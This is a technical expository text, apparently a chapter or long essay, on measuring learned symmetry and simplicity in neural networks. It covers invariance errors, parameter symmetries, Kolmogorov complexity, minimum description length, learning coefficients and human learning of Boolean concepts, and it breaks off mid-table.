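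A designer can build a symmetry into a network, but training alone seldom produces one exactly. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) notes that networks trained on transformed copies of their inputs tend towards the symmetry but are not guaranteed to reach it. For such networks, measuring how close they come is more informative than testing whether the symmetry is exact.

The two properties to measure are invariance and equivariance:

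$$\text{invariance: } f(gx)=f(x),\qquad \text{equivariance: } f(gx)=\rho(g)\,f(x),$$

where ρ(g) is a known transformation of the output that matches g. If a chemist rotates a molecule, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A model of the energy should therefore be invariant to rotation, and a model of the forces should be equivariant. Invariance is the special case in which ρ(g) does nothing.

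To measure either property, the analyst applies the transformations to a sample of inputs, runs the model on every copy, undoes the expected change in each output, and compares the results. The crudest comparison is whether the label changes. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of showing a cat and gives the mirror image 0.7. The classifier passes because it labels both images "cat", although its probability fell by 0.2. *SEIS* (2026) describes measuring this kind of prediction stability as a common approach, and one version of it takes the model's confidence into account.

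A finer measure is the spread of the outputs. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) defines an equivariance error that, in the case of invariance, is

$$A(f,x)=\sqrt{\;\underset{g}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\big|f(gx)-\bar f(x)\big|^2\;},$$

where f̄(x) is the mean output over all transformed copies of x. For the photograph, the mean is 0.8 and the error is 0.1. The result is the same whichever copy one starts from, and adding an exactly invariant function to the model does not alter it. It does depend on the units, however, since doubling every output doubles the error. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) uses a relative error instead. For a linear layer, it divides the discrepancy by the size of the weights and of the input, so rescaling either one has no effect.

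Spread can also be compared with the model's other mistakes. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) proves that squared error, taken over the transformed copies, splits exactly into two parts: the error of the mean prediction, and the variance of the predictions around that mean. If the photograph does show a cat, the target is 1 and

$$\frac{(1-0.9)^2+(1-0.7)^2}{2}=0.05=\underbrace{(1-0.8)^2}_{0.04}+\underbrace{0.1^2}_{0.01}.$$

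A fifth of the loss comes from the model's failure to respect the symmetry. This figure is the easiest to interpret because it gives the failure as a share of the model's total error. In one network that predicts the forces on atoms, this share had a correlation of 0.94 over the course of training with the variance of the weights in the layer that outputs the forces. A quantity computed from the weights can therefore track a property of the function the network computes, but there is no reason to expect the same relation in a network built differently.

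Hidden layers are harder to test because nobody knows in advance what ρ(g) should be. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* avoids having to specify it by computing the normalised mutual information between a layer's response to an input and its response to the transformed input. The maximum value implies that each response determines the other, as equivariance requires. But any layer that keeps all the information in its input reaches this maximum for every reversible transformation, however complicated, because one could in principle recover the input, transform it and run the layer again. A high score in an early layer may therefore mean only that the layer has discarded no information.

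A perfect invariance score doesn't show that a model is good, because a classifier that answers "cat" to everything is invariant to every transformation. For this kind of reason, Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022) designed the measures in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* to be separate from loss and accuracy. Whether symmetry improves performance on new data has to be tested separately. A symmetry that a model has learned from examples may also weaken on inputs unlike its training data, so a score measured on ordinary photographs is weak evidence of how invariant the model is on X-rays.

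### Symmetries of the parameters

Since swapping hidden units leaves the function unchanged, a layer of 512 units has 512! equivalent orderings, and picking out one of them takes

$$\log_2(512!)\approx 3{,}875 \text{ bits}.$$

A file that lists a layer's units in an arbitrary order uses some of its bits to record that order, which doesn't affect the function the model computes. For a layer of 512 units, each with 512 incoming weights at 32 bits per weight, the incoming weights take about 8.4 million bits, and the ordering accounts for less than 0.05% of that.

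Rescaling wastes more. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, measured the effect of both symmetries on capacity. They studied networks of rectified linear units (ReLU), the kind of unit in the 1,000-unit network that computes 2x + 1. Their measure is the covering number N(ε): the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class lies within ε of at least one of them. Its logarithm is the number of bits needed to specify a function in the class to accuracy ε. With S parameters, H units that can be rescaled and G possible reorderings, their upper bound for networks with bounded weights gives

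$$\log_2 N(\varepsilon)\;\le\;(S-H)\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\;-\;\log_2 G\;+\;\text{constant}.$$

In the 1,000-unit network, S is 3,001 and H is 1,000, so halving the permitted error takes S − H = 2,001 more bits rather than 3,001. Each unit stores three numbers to produce one bend in the graph. Apart from its direction, two continuous numbers describe the bend, its position and its change in slope, so one of the three stored numbers is redundant. Reordering the units saves a fixed log₂(1000!), or about 8,529 bits, at any accuracy. Deng and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so S − H is the smallest possible multiplier for a fixed architecture.

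They also showed that, for ReLU networks of several common designs, rescaling and reordering are the only sufficiently regular transformations of the whole parameter space that preserve the function. Particular parameter settings can have further redundancy. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) calls a symmetry "universal" if it holds at every parameter setting and an equivalence "accidental" if it holds only at some. In the network for 2x + 1, the freedom to redistribute outgoing weight within each group of 500 units is accidental, because it would fail if the units' incoming weights pointed in different directions or their biases made them bend at different points. A count of universal symmetries can therefore miss most of the redundancy in a trained network.

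Transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, have a richer set of parameter symmetries. Each attention head compares inputs using the product of two weight matrices, called query and key. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* describes how one can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and cancel the change in the key matrix, leaving every output the same. The value and output matrices have the same symmetry. In a head that turns 768-number inputs into 64-number queries, keys and values, each symmetry has 64², or 4,096, degrees of freedom. The two together have 8,192, equal to about 4% of the head's 196,608 weights.

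This redundancy matters when judging a network's simplicity from its internal activity. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) measured how similar each network's hidden activity was for each pair of inputs, then compared these patterns of similarity across networks. They started from two-unit networks trained on exclusive or, a small logical task, and added units without changing the functions the networks computed. Some networks that computed the same function then had nearly uncorrelated patterns, while some that computed different functions had highly correlated ones. An added unit can respond strongly to the inputs without affecting the output, because its outgoing weight is zero or other units cancel it.

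Theiss and colleagues also found conditions that remove the ambiguity. Choosing a parameter setting with the smallest weights among all those that compute the same function can make the pattern of similarity unique and make each feature's prominence reflect its contribution to the function. Without such a rule, a tidy or untidy pattern of hidden activity may reflect only how the function is encoded.

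### Does parameter symmetry limit complexity?

Parameter symmetry makes a network look more complex than it is, and it may also affect what the network learns. The argument for this second effect depends on the difference between a symmetry and a symmetric state. Swapping two hidden units is a symmetry because it preserves the network's function at every setting of the weights. The weights are in a symmetric state when the swap also leaves them unchanged, which happens only if the two units are identical.

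Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight according to its effect on the error. Identical units have identical effects, so they receive identical changes and stay identical. *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2024) proves that a network that starts in a symmetric state behaves throughout training like a network with fewer parameters. The effective number of parameters is the dimension of the set of parameter settings that the symmetry leaves unchanged. The network for 2x + 1 has two groups of 500 identical units, so training from that starting point could adjust only three numbers per group, plus the final bias. The network would have 7 effective parameters out of 3,001, and its graph could never have more than two bends.

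In an experiment on handwritten digits, researchers started a network with some of its hidden units identical. The more units were identical, the worse the solution training got stuck at. When they removed the symmetry by adding fixed random offsets to the parameters and penalising large weights, the starting state no longer affected the final solution. This is good evidence that the symmetry caused training to get stuck, because the researchers intervened on the symmetry itself, but they had deliberately started the network in a state where it would get stuck.

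*Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much broader hypothesis, that training leads a network to a degree of symmetry at which its complexity matches the task's. On this view, units become distinct when fitting the data requires it, and noise in training or penalties on large weights push unneeded units back together. A wide network could then end up with no more effective parameters than a narrow one.

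Several of their experiments fit the hypothesis. In one, they trained a network to imitate another, starting with weights close to zero, so that its units were almost identical. The error fell in steps, which coincided with pairs of units moving apart. In another, they counted how many of 63 pairs of units ended up close together. The count was higher when the network being imitated had fewer units, when the data were noisier, and when the inputs were weaker. A small transformer gave similar results. With a penalty on large weights or noisy training, the number of independent directions in a network's hidden activity levelled off as they made the network wider. Two image models, with about 80 million and 300 million parameters, had similar degrees of symmetry in their attention layers.

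The evidence for the full hypothesis is weaker than the evidence for the trap. The theorem covers an exactly symmetric start, but networks normally start from random weights. Most of the new results are correlations in small networks, which could arise if simple tasks need few distinct units for some other reason. The measurement also counts two units as the same if their weights differ by less than a chosen threshold, which was usually between 0.05 and 0.2 but was 1 in one experiment. Rescaling a unit in a ReLU network changes the distance between its weights and another unit's without changing the function the network computes. The researchers say that most of their examples need symmetry together with something else, such as a penalty on large weights, and that some of the same phenomena may occur without symmetry.

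If the hypothesis is right, the effective dimension measures parsimony by constraints, as effective parameter counts do. It measures how many ways training can still change the network, not how many transformations of the input leave the output unchanged.

### From symmetry to a short description

The function's own symmetries do shorten its description. A table for an arbitrary yes/no rule on seven bits needs 128 bits, one for each input. If the rule ignores the order of the bits, its answer depends only on how many of them are 1. That number runs from 0 to 7, so eight bits are enough, one for each count. Majority vote and parity (whether the number of ones is odd) are two of the 256 rules of this kind.

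Smaller sets of symmetries save less. The table needs one answer for each group of inputs that the symmetries turn into one another.

| Reorderings that preserve the answer | Number of symmetries | Bits in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Only the identity | 1 | 128 |
| The identity and reversing the order | 2 | 72 |
| Moving the bits round in a circle | 7 | 20 |
| Every reordering | 5,040 | 8 |

Symmetry shortens the description of a rule only if the symmetries themselves can be described briefly, because a complete description must also specify which symmetries apply. The symmetries of the sets in this table have short descriptions, but others may not. If every reshuffling of the 128 inputs is eligible, a rule with 64 yes answers and 64 no answers has an enormous symmetry group, made up of all reshufflings within each half. Given the group, one bit is enough to specify which half gets "yes".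 But specifying the group means specifying the two halves, which is all the rest of the information in the rule.

Approximate symmetry can save bits too. The altered majority vote has no exact symmetry except the identity, so going by the table, it would take 128 bits to describe. But giving the symmetric rule in 8 bits and listing the six exceptions at 7 bits each takes only 50 bits, plus a few more for the number of exceptions. The number of bits saved depends on how rare the exceptions are, which can be seen from a measure of approximate invariance but not from a count of exact symmetries.

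*Compositional Symmetry as Compression* (Ruffini, 2025) extends the link to continuous transformations. If every image in a collection comes from one reference image through a family of transformations with r adjustable numbers, the reference image, the family and r numbers per image describe the whole collection. Photographs of a rigid object at different positions and angles come close to this. The paper is a theoretical proposal with no experiments. It assumes that natural data arise in this way, and Ruffini concedes that this assumption may not help when the underlying set of configurations is very complex.

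A rule can have a short description even if it has no symmetry under reordering of its input bits. One example on seven bits is the rule "answer yes if no 1 comes after a 0", which accepts 0000000, 1000000, 1100000 and so on up to 1111111. Reordering the bits doesn't change the number of ones, and the rule accepts exactly one input for each number of ones, so a reordering that preserves the rule must leave every accepted input unchanged. Only the identity does this, so symmetry under reordering can't be used to simplify the rule's table. Yet a one-line program can compute the rule by checking that the bits never go from 0 to 1. A network that computed this rule would get the lowest possible score on exact symmetry under reordering and one of the best on description length.

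## Estimating the shortest description

Kolmogorov complexity turns program length into a measure for any object that one can write as a string of bits. Fix a universal machine U, which amounts to a programming language able to express any computation. The complexity of a string x is then

$$K_U(x)=\min\{\,|p| : U(p)=x\,\},$$

the length in bits of the shortest program p that outputs x and stops. In the version that Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, every program must also mark its own end. A string of a million zeros has a very short program. Most strings have none, because short programs are scarce: fewer than one string in a thousand has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string itself.

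For a learned model, x can be the file of weights or the function that the weights compute. A program for the function has to return the right output for every input. A program of fixed length can run the network from its weights, so K of the function exceeds K of the weights by at most that length. K of the function may be far smaller than K of the weights, as with the irregular weights that compute y = 2x + 1. Compressing the weights therefore gives only an upper bound on the function's complexity.

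The choice of language changes K, but by a bounded amount. If V is a second language, someone can write an interpreter for V in U, and putting that interpreter in front of any V program makes it a U program. The same works in reverse, so

$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c,$$

where c depends on the two languages but not on x. This is the invariance theorem.

### Why there is only an upper bound

No program can compute K for every string. Suppose one could, and that it was a million bits long. A slightly longer program could use it to check all strings, shortest first, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds two million bits. If the search added a thousand bits, this longer program would be about 1,001,000 bits long, but it would print a string that no program shorter than two million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

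The length of any program that prints x is an upper bound on K(x). Running all programs in parallel will eventually find the shortest one, but we may not be able to recognise it, because a shorter program may still be running and no general method can tell whether it will ever stop. Since estimates of K are upper bounds, a low estimate is evidence that an object is simple, provided it includes everything needed to rebuild the object, while a high estimate may only mean that the compressor missed a pattern.

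### Rigging the language

The invariance theorem doesn't limit the size of the constant c. For any function f, however irregular, we can define a language V in which the one-bit program 0 means f and every other program is a 1 followed by an ordinary U program. V can still express every computation, and the shortest description of any other function is at most one bit longer in V than in U. But f has a complexity of 1 in V. The theorem still holds because c is about as large as the length of f's shortest description in U.

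The constant between two ordinary languages may not matter for a large network, since an interpreter of ten million bits is small compared with weights that take up ten billion. For yes/no rules on seven bits, the constant can determine which rules count as simple, because a rule's full table has only 128 bits and an interpreter for a practical language is usually much longer.

Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, criticises a well-known argument for simplicity based on "Occam algorithms", which search only among hypotheses with short descriptions and provably learn from a reasonable number of examples. Herrmann objects that the proof requires a small set of hypotheses, not simple ones, and that a different language would pick out a different set. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reply in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*. They reject his "Anti-Occam" algorithm,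 which searches the most complex hypotheses, partly because there may be no most complex description to start from. There is a minimum description length, so a learner can start there and raise the limit until the search includes the target. They accept the dependence on language and think that whether a problem is learnable may also depend on the representation. Their reply gives a practical reason to search in order of length, but no reason to believe that one model's K, in a chosen language, reflects anything about the model alone.

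The choice of language also affects prediction. Solomonoff's method predicts by giving more prior probability to sequences with shorter programs. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that after ten zeros, an ordinary language makes another zero more probable, while a "gruesome" one, in which ten zeros followed by ones has the shorter program, makes a one more probable. The usual reply is that predictors based on different languages almost surely converge as data accumulate. But these predictors are uncomputable, and Neth shows that the reply fails for computable approximations to them. For any computable predictor, one can compute a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of the one the predictor rates more likely. The predictor gives that whole sequence probability zero, and since two approximations can rule out different sequences, they may disagree forever.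 Convergence is in any case little help in measuring one finished model. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which is sympathetic to Solomonoff's method, concedes that for a short sequence one can always choose a machine that predicts any given continuation. It proposes putting prior knowledge in front of the data, so that the sequence is no longer short.

### Two ways to restrict the language

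Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, proposes that a description should count only if it connects its terms to things people can measure. Suppose a network tells cats from dogs, and each image is described by a coordinate ξ that runs from 0, where the network is sure of "cat", to 1, where it is sure of "dog". The whole network can then be described with one parameter, by answering "cat" if ξ is below 1/2, but only because the definition of ξ contains the network's complexity.

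Scorzato objects that ξ is not measurable. Adversarial examples are images altered so slightly that people see no difference, yet the network gives a different answer with high confidence. ξ can therefore jump from near 0 to near 1 between two images that no observer can tell apart, which Scorzato does not allow a measurable quantity to do. The description must then include the steps that compute ξ from the pixels, and so must include the network's parameters after all.

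The argument rules out one short description. Scorzato acknowledges that it does not rule out another that is both short and measurable, so he treats the standard formulation as the best available estimate. The argument also needs inputs that vary continuously. Anyone can read seven bits exactly, so no imperceptible change can flip a rule's answer, and the requirement does not exclude the rigged language V.

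Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, restrict the language by what was available before the data arrived. They consider functions on the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19, and three observations: 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Two candidates fit:

$$f_1(x)=x,\qquad f_2(x)=x^3-4x^2-6x+9.$$

The first function sends 0 to 0, while the second sends it to 9. Each belongs to a family of 361 functions, so counting hypotheses does not separate them, although the cubic's family looks tailored to the data. A language with f₂ built in would make it the simpler of the two. But the cubic came from the three observations, so somebody would have needed those observations to build the language.

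Ebtekar and colleagues therefore give the universal machine access to a store q containing everything the observer already has, and measure program length relative to that store. If *Hamlet* is in q, a program that outputs its text need only be as long as a command that fetches it. They prove that another predictor can outperform the Solomonoff predictor based on q by at most the information about the data that the other predictor's code contains beyond what is in q, plus a constant. A rigged language gives an advantage only by adding such information.

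This is the better reply for small discrete functions, but it makes simplicity relative to an observer at a particular time. Any published network then has a short description, as *Hamlet* does, because a one-line command can download it. An analyst who wants to measure that network has to leave it out of q, and to fix the contents of q before looking at the results.

### Compressors and two-part codes

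Much of the appeal of a general-purpose compressor is that its description language is fixed in advance. Lempel–Ziv compressors, such as gzip, replace repeated data with a pointer to the earlier occurrence. The length of the compressed file plus the length of the decompressor is an upper bound on K. This bound is low for the 1,000-unit network, whose weights repeat, but not for a network that computes the same line with irregular weights.

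Lempel–Ziv compression also misses regularities that are not repetitions. A pseudorandom generator can expand a 128-bit seed into a million bits with no visible pattern. Gzip's output is still about a million bits long, although the generator's code and the seed are enough to reproduce the original bits exactly.

Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, try to detect more kinds of pattern. They use tables that other researchers made by running huge numbers of small Turing machines and counting how often each small block of bits was produced. The more often a block was produced, the lower its complexity in the table. Their method, QuBD, rounds each weight to a few bits and collects the leading bits of all the weights into one array, the second bits into another, and so on. It cuts each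 array into blocks of at most 4 by 4 and sums their table values, adding only a small amount when a block repeats. The estimates for 100 pretrained image models were lower than for random weights, and most of the structure was in the leading bits.

The total is not a true upper bound on K, however. The underlying formula counts each distinct block once and records how often it occurs but not where, so nobody could rebuild the weights from it. A billion random bits fill 62.5 million 4-by-4 blocks, but only 65,536 distinct blocks are possible, so the sum has at most 65,536 terms and falls far short of a billion. QuBD is more useful for comparing networks of the same size than for estimating K in bits.

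A two-part code separates the pattern in data from the noise. It first describes a model M and then the data D with the help of M, and the minimum description length (MDL) rule picks the model with the smallest total:

$$L(M)+L(D\mid M).$$

Suppose that a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. A fair-coin model has no parameter to state and encodes the tosses in 1,000 bits. A model with a 60% chance of heads encodes them in 971 bits, but its description must also include the 60%. An estimate from n tosses is uncertain by roughly 1/√n, so the 60% only has to be stated to that precision, which takes about ½ log₂ 1,000, or 5 bits. The total is 976 bits, so the biased model gives the shorter description. With 520 heads, a biased model would take 999 + 5 = 1,004 bits, so the fair-coin model would give the shorter one.

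Encoding d parameters adds (d/2) log n to the code length. In natural logarithms, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is twice the total length of this two-part code. Researchers also use two-part codes to score explanations of networks, with M as the explanation.

The obvious way to shorten L(M) for a network is to store its weights less precisely or remove some. In a network with a million 32-bit weights, 90% of them zero, the remaining 100,000 values take 3.2 million bits. Recording their positions takes about another 469,000 bits. The total is 11.5% of the original 32 million bits, rather than the 10% expected from the count of non-zero weights. Rounding the non-zero values to 4 bits each would reduce them to 400,000 bits, fewer than their positions take.

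### The learning coefficient

How coarsely one can round the weights depends on how much error one accepts and on the shape of the loss around the trained setting. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, makes this precise. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the best. As ε shrinks,

$$V(\varepsilon)\;\approx\; c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

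The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m, called the multiplicity, makes a smaller correction. If good settings fill a fraction V of the parameter space, specifying that region takes about log(1/V) bits. With n data points, a sensible tolerance is about 1/n, so the description takes about λ log n bits.

Three loss functions of two parameters, w₁ and w₂, show what λ depends on.

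| Loss above the minimum | Settings within ε | λ | λ log₂ n for n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | A disc of radius √ε | 1 | 19.9 bits |
| w₁² | A strip of half-width √ε | 1/2 | 10.0 bits |
| w₁⁴ | A strip of half-width ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 5.0 bits |

In the first row, λ is half the parameter count, as in the classical formula. This holds for regular models, where each parameter setting gives a different distribution and the loss rises quadratically in every direction. In the second row, w₂ has no effect, so it adds nothing to the description length. In the third row, w₁ also needs less precision.

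Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, extended MDL to singular models like these. They proved that some two-part code exceeds the ideal length by only

$$\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+\text{constant},$$

provided that the data points are independent and the model class contains the true distribution. The code gives shorter descriptions to distributions that take up more of the parameter space. The architecture thus plays the part of the programming language, and the measured complexity is relative to it.

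The 1,000-unit network shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that all the inputs lie between −1 and 1, every unit has an incoming weight of 1, a bias of 2 and an outgoing weight of 0.002, and the final bias is −3. Every unit is then active, and the output is 1,000 × 0.002 × (x + 2) − 3 = 2x + 1. Small changes to the weights still give a straight line, so only its slope and intercept have to be right, and the learning coefficient λ is 1. With a million data points, the classical formula gives about 29,900 bits because it counts all 3,001 parameters, while using the learning coefficient gives about 20 bits.

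The original setting, with half the incoming weights at −1 and the hidden biases at zero, computes the same line, but all its units bend at x = 0. Small changes to this setting can put a kink or a near-step in the middle of the data, so more conditions must hold for the network to keep computing the line, and the coefficient is at least 2. The *local* learning coefficient therefore depends on both the parameter setting and the range of the data, and two networks that agree on every input in that range can have different coefficients.

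For large networks nobody can derive λ, so researchers estimate it. They sample settings near the trained weights w*, favouring those with low loss, and calculate

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big[\text{mean loss of the samples}-\text{loss at } w^*\big],$$

where β sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. If the loss rises steeply in many directions, the estimate is high.

Urdshals and colleagues compared such estimates with actual compression in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss had risen by 0.5, then recorded how many levels remained. Over much of training, this number rose linearly with the estimated coefficient (R² = 0.98).

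This is the most direct evidence so far that the coefficient tracks compressibility, but several things weaken it. The fits leave out some checkpoints. Both quantities rise with training time, which could account for some of their agreement. The theory predicts a linear relationship with the bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, but the reported fit uses the number of levels itself, and the two relationships are hard to tell apart over a narrow range. The tolerance is also loose, since a rise of 0.5 in natural-log units lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 39%. The estimates also depend on the settings of the sampling procedure, and there is no known true value to check them against.

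The Pythia models became harder to compress as training went on, while Bakhtiarifard and colleagues report that complexity falls as networks learn. Both results can be right because QuBD measures regularity in the weights themselves, and random starting weights have none. The compression test instead measures how precisely one must state the weights to preserve the loss, and rounding barely affects the loss of a network that has learned nothing. Whether training simplifies a network therefore depends on whether the description must reproduce the weights or only the performance.

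### Weight norm and program length

Engineers commonly train networks with weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero. Since rescaling alone can make the norm smaller, a small norm is weak evidence of simplicity in general. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a much stronger connection for one kind of network. Divide each weight by δ, the spacing between allowed weight values, raise its absolute value to a power p of at least 1, and add up the results. If W(f) is the smallest total that any network computing f can have, then

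$$\frac{W(f)\,\log_2 K(f)}{K(f)}\;\text{ approaches }1\text{ as }K(f)\text{ grows without limit.}$$

For p = 2, the total is the sum of squared weights in units of δ². W(f) is therefore close to K(f)/log₂ K(f) once K(f) is large enough. The theorem covers functions that a program can compute for every input.

The result depends on several assumptions about the network. It is a looped transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly and gains a new memory position at each step, so it can run any program. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ, up to a fixed maximum. Intermediate calculations use exact fractions, and the network can be as wide as needed.

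Fixed precision blocks the rescaling trick, because a weight that isn't zero must be at least δ in size. A network's total, N, is therefore at least its number of non-zero weights. After discarding unused units, one can describe the network by listing the positions of its non-zero weights, at about log₂ N bits each, and a short program can then simulate it. So K(f) is at most about N log₂ N. In the other direction, Musat encodes a program in the pattern of zeros in a matrix whose entries are all 0 or δ. A small circuit reads the program, and the rest of the network runs it. Each non-zero weight then stores close to log₂ K bits, nearly all of them in its position.

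Functions of practical size are far from this limit. For a function with a K of a million bits, K/log₂ K is about 50,000, but the matrix in Musat's proof would need about 375,000 non-zero entries, or 7.5 times as many. At a billion bits, it would need 2.9 times K/log₂ K. A better construction might close some of the gap. The constant from the invariance theorem also becomes negligible only as K grows, so the result doesn't help in choosing a language for a small function.

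The theorem is about the smallest norm among all networks that compute f. A network with a small norm must compute a function with a short program, and Musat also derives a generalisation bound from this. We can't infer the program's length from a large norm, since another network with a much smaller norm may compute the same function. Musat shows that the network at the global minimum of the training loss plus a weight penalty compresses the data almost as well as the best two-part code based on K, if the strength of the penalty suits the complexity of the task. But training may not find the global minimum, and the paper does not analyse training.

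Random initial weights don't supply the missing step either. Musat considered ever larger networks with independently drawn weights. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, small norms become vanishingly rare, and if it stays finite, almost no network ever produces any output. Other researchers have reported that ordinary networks favour functions with low K, but that evidence is separate from this theorem.

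### Noise and running time

K does not distinguish rich structure from noise. A photograph of an animal has patterns that a network can learn. Shuffling its pixels destroys almost all of those patterns but raises K, because the shuffled image has no description much shorter than a list of its pixels. Similarly, a network that has memorised a million random labels computes a function with a very high K, though the function has no structure to understand. The two-part code partly fixes this by putting noise in the second part.

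K also doesn't count running time. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, which was trained on board games by playing against itself, without learning from human games. The rules of the game and the learning algorithm are short. If the run used pseudorandom numbers and repeatable arithmetic, then the rules, the algorithm and the seed are a complete description of the trained weights, even though recovering the weights from it requires repeating all the training. By this measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing, yet it plays better than any person.

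One remedy is a deadline. Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi (2008), in *On Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences*, define the time-bounded complexity of x as the length of the shortest program that produces it within t steps, where t depends on the length of x. The measure then depends on the chosen deadline as well as on the language. Levin complexity does without a deadline. As *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains, it considers length and time together:

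$$Kt(x)=\min_p\{\,|p|+\log_2 (\text{running time of } p)\,\}.$$

Each doubling of the running time adds one bit to the score. A 100-bit program that takes 2⁵⁰ steps scores 150, which is worse than the 145 scored by a 140-bit program that takes 32 steps. Unlike K, Kt is computable, because we can test whether Kt(x) is at most n by running each program p for up to 2^(n − |p|) steps. Levin (1984), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, also showed that trying candidate solutions in order of increasing Kt is, up to a constant factor, the fastest general way to search for an answer that can be checked quickly.

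However, Kt counts only the logarithm of the running time, so even a very long computation adds little to it. If retraining a network takes 10²³ operations, Kt adds only about 76 bits to the length of the training program, and AlphaZero would still score as extremely simple. A fixed time limit is a cruder measure, but it may be more useful for learned models, because a limit long enough to run the network but too short to retrain it would exclude the training program.

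Finzi and colleagues combine a limit on computation with the two-part code. Among models that run within the limit, they take the one that gives the shortest total description of the data. They call the length of the model part *epiplexity* and the length of the rest, which encodes what the model cannot predict, *time-bounded entropy*. Repetitive code has little of either. Shuffled pixels and the output of a good pseudorandom generator have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no model within the limit can predict them. The animal photograph has far more epiplexity than either.

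A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. If the loss averages half a bit per token above its final value over a million tokens, the estimate is 500,000 bits. A more rigorous method adds up the differences between the predictions of a teacher network and those of a student network that learns from it. Both estimates are relative to a particular kind of learner, and a high estimate is often welcome because it means there was a lot to learn. The estimates also depend on the time limit. An observer with enough computation to repeat AlphaZero's training could use the short program, and for that observer AlphaZero's games would contain far less structure.

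## Six small rules ranked by every measure

Three yes/no features make only eight objects, so we can calculate each measure by hand for a rule that sorts them. Psychologists also know how hard people find such rules to learn. In 1961 Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins asked people to learn rules that split eight objects into two groups of four. The objects might be large or small, black or white, and square or triangular. In one version of the task, people saw one object at a time, guessed its group and gradually learned the rule.

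### The six types

There are 70 ways to choose four objects out of eight, but many differ only in labelling. "Black objects" and "large objects", for example, are the same type of rule. The eight objects can be placed at the corners of a cube, with an edge between any two that differ in exactly one feature. There are 6 ways to reorder the three features and 8 ways to choose which of them have their values swapped, so there are 6 × 8 = 48 relabellings, which are the symmetries of the cube. Two rules are of the same type if a symmetry turns one into the other, and there are six types. In the table, a, b and c are the features, and 010 stands for the object with a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0.

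| Type | Rule for the positive group | Positive objects | Position on the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | a is 0 | 000, 001, 010, 011 | One face |
| II | a and b are the same | 000, 001, 110, 111 | Two parallel edges on opposite sides of the centre |
| III | If c is 0, a must be 0; if c is 1, b must be 0 | 000, 001, 010, 101 | A path along three edges that run in three different directions |
| IV | At most one feature is 1 | 000, 001, 010, 100 | A corner and its three neighbours |
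| V | a is 0, except that 111 takes the place of 011 | 000, 001, 010, 111 | Three corners of a face, plus the corner farthest from the middle one |
| VI | The number of 1s is even | 000, 011, 101, 110 | Four corners with no edge between any two |

People learned type I most easily, then type II, then types III, IV and V with about equal difficulty. Type VI, which is parity on three features, was the hardest. This order became a standard test for theories of how people learn categories.

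### Formula length and symmetry disagree about parity

*Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) proposed that the difficulty of a rule is proportional to its Boolean complexity. This is the number of times features appear in the shortest formula for the rule that uses only AND, OR and NOT. Type II, for example, is "(a and b) or (not a and not b)", in which features appear four times. Feldman's lengths for the six types were 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which match the classical order exactly.

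Finding the shortest formula is intractable in general, so Feldman used an approximate method, which missed some shorter formulas. His formula for type III, "(not a and not (b and c)) or (a and not b and c)", mentions variables six times. The formula "(not a and not c) or (not b and c)" picks out the same four objects with only four mentions. *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts* (Vigo, 2006) reported that shorter formulas like this one no longer predict the classical order. *The acquisition of Boolean concepts*, a review of the field by Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, gives the corrected lengths as 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10. Types II and III now tie, although people in the original experiments found type II easier.

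Goodwin and Johnson-Laird also see no good reason to restrict the language to AND, OR and NOT. Exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true, would be an obvious addition. It shortens type II to "not (a xor b)", type V to "not (a xor (b and c))" and type VI to "not (a xor b xor c)".

| Type | Feldman's length | Shortest with AND, OR, NOT | Shortest with exclusive-or as well | Cube symmetries that preserve the positive group | Classical difficulty |
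|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | Easiest |
| II | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 | Second |
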